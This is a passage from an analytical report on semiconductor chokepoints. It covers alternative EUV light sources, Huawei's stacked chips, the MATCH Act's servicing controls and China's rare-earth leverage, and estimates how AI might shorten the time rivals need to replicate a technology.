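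According to 陳, in *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*, one xLight source could supply up to 20 scanners and has a theoretical output of about 5,000 watts. Divided among 20 scanners, that is 250 watts each before any losses, compared with 600 watts from ASML's best commercial source. A fab would also need a backup, since a fault in a shared source would stop every scanner it supplies. xLight eventually wants to use wavelengths of 2 to 7 nanometres, which would require new mirrors because the coatings on today's mirrors suit only light near 13.5 nanometres.

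xLight also needs ASML's cooperation, because it plans to supply light to ASML's scanners rather than build its own. ASML's chief executive has acknowledged working with xLight on a technical demonstration but called it a long journey. In August, *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* (Liang, 2026) described xLight's hopes for an agreement. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* cited a JPMorgan note saying ASML saw no reason to try free-electron lasers. Tom's Hardware expects these lasers to need a decade or more to rival tin droplets in production. By then ASML's own sources may be much more powerful. Jacobs's *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts* reports that ASML thinks its design could reach 1,500 or even 2,000 watts.

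### Why ASML gave up discharge sources

A discharge source makes EUV light by sending a strong electric current through tin vapour. In the laser-assisted version, a laser first vaporises the tin. *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* (Hutcheson, 2025) largely accepts that such sources are simpler, smaller and more energy-efficient than ASML's. But they are too weak for volume production, so a fab using them would have to be larger and would cost far more. Hutcheson says ASML chose to fire lasers at tin droplets because this was about ten times better for its customers' profits. He counts only one scanner delivered with a discharge source, to Imec in 2011, presumably leaving out the earlier demonstration machines.

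Discharge sources are hard to scale partly because the electrodes sit close to the plasma, and more power wears them out faster. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, according to Chinese media cited by Asia Times. If the team measured this at the plasma, and the source loses as much light as Cymer's 2017 design, about 20 watts would reach the scanner. Exposing a wafer would then take more than six minutes at the lower transmission calculated earlier. SiCarrier previously disclosed work on discharge sources, but 聯合新聞網's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟* now lists the company among those working on laser-driven plasma. It may be switching to that method or pursuing both.

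Like the start-ups' laser-driven prototypes, discharge sources could still help with inspecting masks and testing resists.

Another Chinese group keeps the tin droplets but replaces the carbon dioxide laser with a solid-state one, a type that Chinese industry already makes in large numbers. Its leader, Lin Nan, used to work for ASML. Asia Times reports that his team converted 3.42 percent of the laser energy into usable EUV light, compared with a commercial standard of 5.5 percent. That result came from a laboratory experiment and does not show how long such a source could run.

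### Substrate's X-ray machine

The San Francisco start-up Substrate wants to replace the EUV machine with a tool that uses a compact particle accelerator to make X-rays. Substrate claims that the tool has printed 12-nanometre features that vary by only about 0.25 nanometres across a wafer, and that it needs just one exposure per layer (Howells, 2026, *Could X-ray lithography disrupt the economics of advanced chip manufacturing?*). Substrate also says a tool would cost $50 million, a tenth of the price of ASML's most advanced machine.

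These claims all come from Substrate, which keeps most of the technical details secret. Even if they are true, they give little information about how fast the machine works, how many defects it causes or how well it aligns one layer with the next.

X-rays also make random variation worse. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 2,900 EUV photons land on a square 12 nanometres wide, and that number varies randomly by about 2 percent. An X-ray photon with a wavelength of 1 nanometre carries 13.5 times as much energy, so the same dose delivers only about 220 photons to the square and the variation rises to about 7 percent. Many of the X-ray photons would also pass through the resist without being absorbed. Substrate would need a more absorbent resist, a higher dose or both.

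莊's *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一* reports that Substrate has to develop new resists, masks and optics, and that stray X-rays could damage the transistors. Experts cited in the article expect Substrate to need at least five more years. Howells thinks the move from laboratory to factory could take a decade or more. Substrate plans to run its own fabs, so it does not have to persuade TSMC to take a risk on its machine, but it would have to learn the rest of chipmaking too.

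### Stacked circuits on older machines

Huawei has already found a partial way around EUV. Its Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, on sale since September 2026, is the first chip to use LogicFolding. SMIC is believed to make the circuits by multipatterning. LogicFolding then spreads them over two layers of silicon, bonded face to face with about 50 million vertical connections. Signals travel shorter distances, which saves time and energy.

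Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* describes a teardown showing that the chip's lower layer holds mostly memory and connections to other chips, while most of the computing happens in the upper layer. The design is less radical than its name suggests, since AMD already stacks memory on processors, though with connections much further apart.

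Huawei says its two-layer chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million. If that figure counts the transistors in both layers over the area of one, each layer averages 119 million, fewer than before. Each processor also uses about 70 percent more silicon than its predecessor. Stacking therefore improves the chip but doesn't produce more chips per wafer, which is a serious drawback for a country short of advanced wafers.

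The energy savings also come partly from using more silicon. A circuit's switching power is proportional to

P ∝ CV²f,

where C is the electrical capacitance that it switches, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. According to Global Times' *Huawei paper reveals denser Kirin 2026 chip consumes less energy*, Huawei cut the voltage of the chip's AI unit from 0.85 to 0.55 volts and its frequency by 63 percent. Those changes alone would reduce power by about 85 percent, but Huawei reports a reduction of 66 percent. The difference suggests that the unit switches about 2.2 times as much capacitance, which fits the teardown's finding that its area grew by 150 percent. Huawei got the same performance by running more circuits more slowly. An AI accelerator in a data centre would save less power this way if its owner wanted to run it at full speed.

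Heat is another problem. In an earlier folded signal processor, power fell by 25 percent but area shrank by 40 percent, so heat per unit of area rose. Bernstein's analysts call the new chip an underestimated breakthrough, but they too see yield and heat as obstacles to large-scale production, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones, which may mean that few of the stacks work.

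LogicFolding also leaves Huawei dependent on SMIC's ASML scanners and older American tools, as TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* points out. Huawei does not treat stacking as a replacement for EUV. Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, has confirmed that China is also developing EUV machines, according to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*.

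### More chips instead of better ones

China can also make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Huawei is developing a common data link and optical connections for its AI systems, and expects to pack more than 100 times as much hardware into the same space by 2035, according to Global Times' *Huawei paper details major chip breakthroughs, 100-fold AI scaling target*.

CSIS estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It argued that China could still compete by concentrating enough of its accelerators in one laboratory, but it expects this to stop working once training a leading model takes millions of them, perhaps by 2030. Larger systems also use more electricity and need more high-bandwidth memory, which China lacks.

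### How much of the old chain remains

A working accelerator source would replace the tin droplets, the drive laser and the collector, which are some of the hardest parts of an EUV machine to perfect. But 陳 puts the whole light source at only about 15 percent of the machine's material cost. The table tracks Tsinghua's storage ring through the milestones.

| Milestone | What the ring has to do | What China still needs besides the ring |
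|---|---|---|
| Physical effect shown | Produce 13.5-nanometre light from microbunches | Measuring instruments |
| Prototype | Send a steady beam into a scanner | Illuminator, projection mirrors, stages |
| First working chips | Expose complete wafers | EUV masks, mask inspection, resist, coating tools |
| Pilot production | Run for months with few faults | A chipmaker to qualify all of these together |
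| High-volume manufacturing | Run almost without interruption, with a backup | Spare parts and steady supplies of masks and resist |
| Production at a scale that matters | Supply dozens of scanners from several rings | Mass production of scanners and mirrors |

Tsinghua has not publicly reported reaching even the first milestone with EUV light. From the second milestone onwards, China would need most of what it would take to copy ASML's machines, including mirrors like those made by Zeiss. Gilli and colleagues add that Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for tools that coat and develop EUV resist. Light from an accelerator is also more laser-like than light from a plasma, so the illuminator would have to smooth out unwanted bright and dark spots.

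Substrate's approach would depend less on ASML's suppliers, but it would have to replace more of what they make.

### Where AI would help most

AI could probably help more with designing an accelerator than with designing a tin-droplet source. The basic physics of electrons in magnetic fields is well understood, so software can simulate thousands of possible rings and reject most of them before anyone builds a magnet. *Longitudinal beam instability driven by coherent radiation in an SSMB laser modulator* (2026) cites work that has already tried machine learning for keeping the beam on course in a microbunching ring. But a simulation can miss effects its designers have not thought of, such as a beam instability. For a discharge source, AI could search for better current pulses, but measuring electrode wear would still take long tests.

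AI may help soonest with stacked circuits, because the factories already exist. Software can search for ways to assign circuits to layers without putting two hot ones on top of each other. In Peking University's own tests, its design tool shortened the wiring by 30 percent. But *华为何庭波更新韬定律论文* (李佳, 2026) reports that Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, expects main processor cores to need another three to five years of exploration. Engineers also need physical trials to work out how to bond the layers accurately and keep wafers flat.

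Developing a new technology involves more design than copying does, so AI could save more time on it, but copying might still be faster. In the earlier example, copying takes nine more years, of which 40 percent is desk work. Suppose a new technology takes 15 years, of which 60 percent is desk work. If AI makes desk work ten times as fast, copying takes 5.8 years and the new technology takes 6.9. AI saves 8.1 years on the new technology and only 3.2 on the copy, but the copy is still ready first. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a new technology can't require much more building and testing than copying if it is to be ready first.

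AI could also make it cheaper to explore several routes at once. If four routes each had a 20 percent chance of success and were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 percent.

The real routes are less independent than that. A country that failed to make good EUV mirrors, for example, could not use a storage ring, a discharge source or a copy of ASML's source for EUV lithography.

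### The American hedge

The United States can buy ASML's machines, but it is already putting $150 million into xLight, which is developing an alternative to their light source. That is less than half the price of one of ASML's newest scanners, so it is a small hedge. It would also do little to reduce American dependence on the Netherlands, because ASML already makes its light sources in San Diego and xLight's customers would still need Dutch scanners with German mirrors. Substrate could remove that dependence if its machine worked in a factory. *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography* (Li, 2026) covers another company with a similar aim.

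## How long would a chokepoint protect its holder's bargaining power?

A chokepoint holder can lose its bargaining power years before a rival replicates the technology, or keep it for years afterwards. Its power depends on how much harm it could do by refusing to supply, and for how long. If it stopped all supplies today, the harm would last roughly

H = T − B,

where T is the time until the buyer's own production is large enough, and B is the time for which stocks and installed machines would keep the buyer going. A country that needs six years to build up its own supply and has a two-year stock would face four bad years. If it doubled the stock and shortened the work to four years, it would face none, even though it had not yet made anything itself.

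Replication may also come long before T ends, because one factory's output is rarely enough. TSMC began 5 nm production with EUV in 2020, the year ASML shipped its hundredth EUV machine. ASML took about six more years to reach the 314 machines now in operation. If China reached the same milestone in 2032 with the help of AI and then expanded at ASML's pace, it would have about 300 machines in 2038.

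### Machines, stocks and servicing

Installed machines protect a buyer for longer than stocks of chemicals do, because a fab uses up chemicals every day but can keep a lithography machine for decades. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so immersion machines Chinese firms bought in 2024 could process several million 7 nm wafers, presumably per year. That seems slightly high, because the institute's theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes per machine per year, at about 100 passes per wafer, gives a total of about two million wafers. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, which would take 80,000 wafers at 20 working dies each. A ban on new machines alone would therefore take years to limit China's production of AI chips. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have also stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject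 US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), which gives no source for the figure.

The holder can do harm faster by withholding servicing. Suppose that without ASML's help, 20 percent of the working machines fail every six months. After three years, only 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, would still run. If local engineers could fix most of the faults and the loss were only 5 percent every six months, 74 percent would still run. Much of the argument about servicing bans is over which case is closer to the truth.

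Replacing the 340 or more DUV machines in Chinese fabs would take at least 17 years at Aishengna's planned rate of 20 immersion machines a year. If Aishengna doubled its output every year after 2027, it would have built 340 machines by early 2031. If each one did only half the work of an ASML machine, China would need 680, which Aishengna would reach in early 2032. China could manage with fewer replacements if it reserved its working ASML machines for advanced chips.

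The holder's bargaining power also depends on its own progress. By the time China can make 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines, ASML will probably be selling much better machines. Withholding them would no longer keep China from making good chips, but it could still keep China from making the best ones. Lacking the best chips would matter a great deal to a country competing for the lead in AI, but very little to a carmaker.

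### If allies refused to supply the United States

Suppose the United States led in AI and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan refused to supply it. No public study seems to estimate how soon each refusal would hurt the United States, so the timings in the table are rough inferences from how fabs use each input.

| Refused input | Main holder | When the shortage would begin | What American firms have |
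|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI processors | Taiwan | Weeks | Intel's fabs; TSMC's fabs in Arizona |
| HBM | South Korea | Weeks to months | Micron |
| Photoresist and mask blanks | Japan | Months, since resist also ages in storage | Qnity, formerly DuPont's electronics business; Lam Research's alternative resist |
| Servicing and parts for lithography machines | Netherlands | Months | ASML's light-source works and service staff in America |
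| New EUV machines | Netherlands | Years, as existing fabs would keep running | xLight and Substrate, both unproven in production |

The American alternatives are weaker than they look because they also depend on allies. Micron makes most of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. In 2025 TSMC's Arizona plant still had to send AI chips to Taiwan for packaging. A refusal would slow the growth of American computing power, but data centres would keep running on the processors they already had, so the country could still use AI to develop substitutes.

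Refusing to supply the United States would also hurt the holders. ASML needs light sources from San Diego and other modules from its factory in Connecticut, so the United States could stop it from finishing new machines. TSMC earned about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers in 2025. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on American military protection. A complete refusal therefore seems unlikely, though a holder could still charge more, deliver late or serve other customers first.

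Europe's current dispute with Washington over ASML gives some idea of how far an ally might go. The French trade minister said the European Union would respond if American legislation harmed companies like ASML (tv3.lt, *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*). He also said the EU would not rush to take a position while Congress was still considering the bill (UA.News, *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*). Neither account mentions a threat to withhold machines from American chipmakers.

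The Netherlands would keep its bargaining power longest, because new EUV machines are the hardest of these inputs to replace. The programme in the earlier example needed almost six years even with AI doing the desk work ten times as fast, though an American programme could draw on ASML's suppliers and former staff in the United States.

### China's rare earths

China showed in 2025 how quickly a refusal to supply can work when factories keep small stocks. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Chinese customs data show that magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week that month because it lacked magnets, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan.

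In June China agreed to approve licences faster, and the United States then lifted restrictions on chip design software it had imposed in May. In October China announced the much broader licensing rules described earlier, but suspended them after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of the month. The United States in turn suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China therefore won concessions within months, though some only reversed measures the United States had introduced during the same dispute.

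Other countries are building substitutes for Chinese rare earths, some faster than others. The Australian company Lynas produced separated dysprosium at its Malaysian plant in May 2025, becoming the first commercial producer outside China. In July the US Defense Department agreed to invest in the American mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. MP Materials plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. Japan's experience suggests that full replacement will take much longer. After China held back shipments in 2010, Japan financed Lynas, but it took more than a decade to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

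Technical knowledge is less of an obstacle to a rival in rare earths than in lithography. Several countries have the ore, and chemists have known for decades how to separate the metals. Private companies have mostly stayed away because Chinese producers can undercut them and because mines take years to open. A government can solve much of that problem by guaranteeing a price, but a company offered the same guarantee for EUV optics would still have to learn how to make them. AI would also help less with rare earths, since most of the remaining work is building mines and plants.

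A magnet shortage can stop a car factory within weeks, but a fab that cannot buy another EUV machine can keep using those it has. China's rare earths therefore give it leverage that works quickly but that other countries can weaken by spending money, while the West's leverage from ASML's machines works more slowly and lasts longer. China could also use its control of rare earths against ASML, because chipmaking tools contain rare-earth magnets.

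### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would make Western export controls work faster by restricting servicing as well as sales. American toolmakers already can't service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Under the bill, servicing includes repairs, spare-part changes during maintenance, software updates, training and remote advice. The restrictions would apply to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and to China's own toolmakers.

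Washington would first ask its allies to adopt matching rules. If they refused, it would impose its own rules on their companies, on the grounds that their machines contain American parts or technology. Under the House bill, Washington would claim authority over any foreign tool with any controlled American content, which would include ASML's.

The versions differ in strictness. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced in April 2026, gave allies 150 days, extendable by 90, and required officials to deny licences for servicing. The Senate version has the same deadline and policy of denial, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

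Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the sponsors softened the House text later that month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) allows 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension. Its main clause on servicing requires a licence but doesn't direct officials to refuse it. However, another clause requires them to certify every year that they review servicing applications under "the same standard", which seems to mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports. ASML's business in China could depend on how officials interpret that phrase.

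The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the substitute, with amendments, by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. In July supporters moved to add the measure to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November the chairmen of three House committees also called for adding it, and the office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, told Zhang that it expected to succeed. In early December the measure was not yet law, and Congress was expected to decide within weeks, according to Hindustan Times.

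Both House versions would expire after five years. If Congress passed the act at the end of 2026, it would lapse at the end of 2031, just before the earliest baseline date for China to produce 7 nm chips on its own immersion machines. Congress could renew it, but by then China might need ASML much less.

### Do controls delay replacement or hasten it?

Supporters of a servicing ban expect it to disable much of China's fleet. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts serious deterioration within a year because the machines need maintenance every six months, a figure it attributes to one unnamed expert. FDD Action (2026) says the bill, which it campaigns for, could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. IO+ expects yields to fall after 12 to 18 months but doesn't name a source.

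ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese fabs would have to stop production. Most of the engineers who service ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are local, and Chinese fabs could hire them. Parts would be harder to replace. An immersion machine regularly needs new components for its laser, which usually come from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. The Chinese company RSLaser could try to supply substitutes, and unauthorised dealers already sell parts for other tools. The House substitute covers some of this, since it lists deep ultraviolet light sources among the components that officials must consider controlling.

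Nobody has tested a complete servicing ban on a fleet this large. The closest evidence is Hanmi's withdrawal of its engineers from SK Hynix, but Patel and colleagues only estimated how soon production would have stopped. Output therefore seems more likely to decline gradually than to collapse suddenly or stay the same, and the speed of the decline would depend mainly on spare parts.

Opponents argue that even a successful ban would backfire by giving Chinese toolmakers customers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese firms had 10 to 15 percent of their home market for chipmaking equipment before the controls. Their share rose to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Bernstein's estimates, cited by Hindustan Times, are lower but also rise, from under 10 percent in 2021 to over 25 percent in 2026. 中财网 gave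 a still lower figure of 13.6 percent for 2025, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

The timing supports the opponents' argument, because chipmakers had preferred foreign machines even though Beijing had subsidised toolmakers since 2014. But after 2022 China also increased its subsidies and told companies to buy domestic equipment, so the market shares do not isolate the effect of the controls. The shares also mainly reflect etching and deposition tools, and Chinese lithography has benefited much less.

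A servicing ban could also help Chinese lithography by giving China some of the records and experienced people it lacks. The lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that ASML's machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could employ ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and study their data. CNAS argues instead that a ban would occupy the few Chinese engineers who understand advanced lithography, because those who have to keep old machines running cannot develop new ones. Both effects could occur, and no evidence shows which would be larger.

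ASML would also lose revenue. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban could reduce it by 14 to 15 percent, according to IO+. Sales in China help pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead. But ASML already expects to depend less on those sales, with China's share falling from 29.1 percent in 2025 to about 20 percent in 2026.

Export controls can cut China's chip output for years and still bring forward the date when it no longer needs foreign tools. Suppose a ban halved China's production of advanced chips from the start of 2028, but made it self-sufficient at the start of 2034 instead of 2036. China would lose the equivalent of three years' output, while the holders' bargaining power would end two years sooner. That trade-off would favour the holders if the most important years for AI came before 2034. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, CSIS defends the controls on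 similar grounds, as a way to widen the American lead in computing power while the United States tries to build very advanced AI first. If AI develops more slowly, the United States and its allies might have gained more by keeping China as a customer.

### Expiring leverage, joint chokepoints and the holders' own AI

A holder that expects to lose its bargaining power soon has less reason to save it. Suppose using a chokepoint leads the buyer to replace it in five years. A holder that would otherwise have kept its power for fifteen years gives up ten by using the chokepoint, but one that would have kept it for six gives up only one. Faster replication through AI would therefore make early use more tempting. Secrecy could do the same, because CSIS expects the United States to discover major Chinese advances one to two years after they happen, so a holder that waits might find that the buyer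 already has a replacement.

The argument that a country will use a chokepoint early because it fears losing it rests mostly on reasoning. China did use its rare earths before other countries had built substitutes, but it was responding to tariffs, and nothing shows that it feared losing its position. The evidence is better that using a chokepoint makes it end sooner. After Japan restricted hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea in 2019, it permanently lost sales there, and China's rare-earth controls led the US government to put public money into the American producer MP Materials.

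Several chokepoints held together should last longer than one. If China had a 50 percent chance of replicating each of three technologies by 2035, and those chances were independent, it would have a 12.5 percent chance of replicating all three. China's AI processors offer some evidence that holding several chokepoints helps, since a shortage of HBM is expected to limit how many Huawei can finish even if SMIC makes enough logic dies. But the chances are not independent, because better AI, more money or more skilled engineers would help with all three technologies.

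The holders would also have to act together, because a buyer that persuaded one of them to keep selling would escape part of the pressure without replicating the technology. CNAS wants to add Germany, for its optics, and South Korea, for its memory, to the existing arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands. The dispute over the MATCH Act shows how hard it could be to keep allies together. UA.News reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said after meeting the US trade representative that allies should agree on export controls rather than have them imposed.

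Holders can use AI too, and ASML's investment in Mistral shows that it intends to. How this affects a rival's lag depends on whether the rival needs to match today's technology or the most advanced technology available. Suppose a rival is twelve years behind ASML and AI doubles the speed of both. The rival reaches ASML's present level in six years instead of twelve, but in those six years ASML makes another twelve years' worth of progress. ASML would lose its power over today's chips sooner but keep its power over the most advanced ones. Its records from working machines could help it widen its lead further. No published measurement shows whether AI has yet sped up ASML's development of new machines, so this too is an inference for now.
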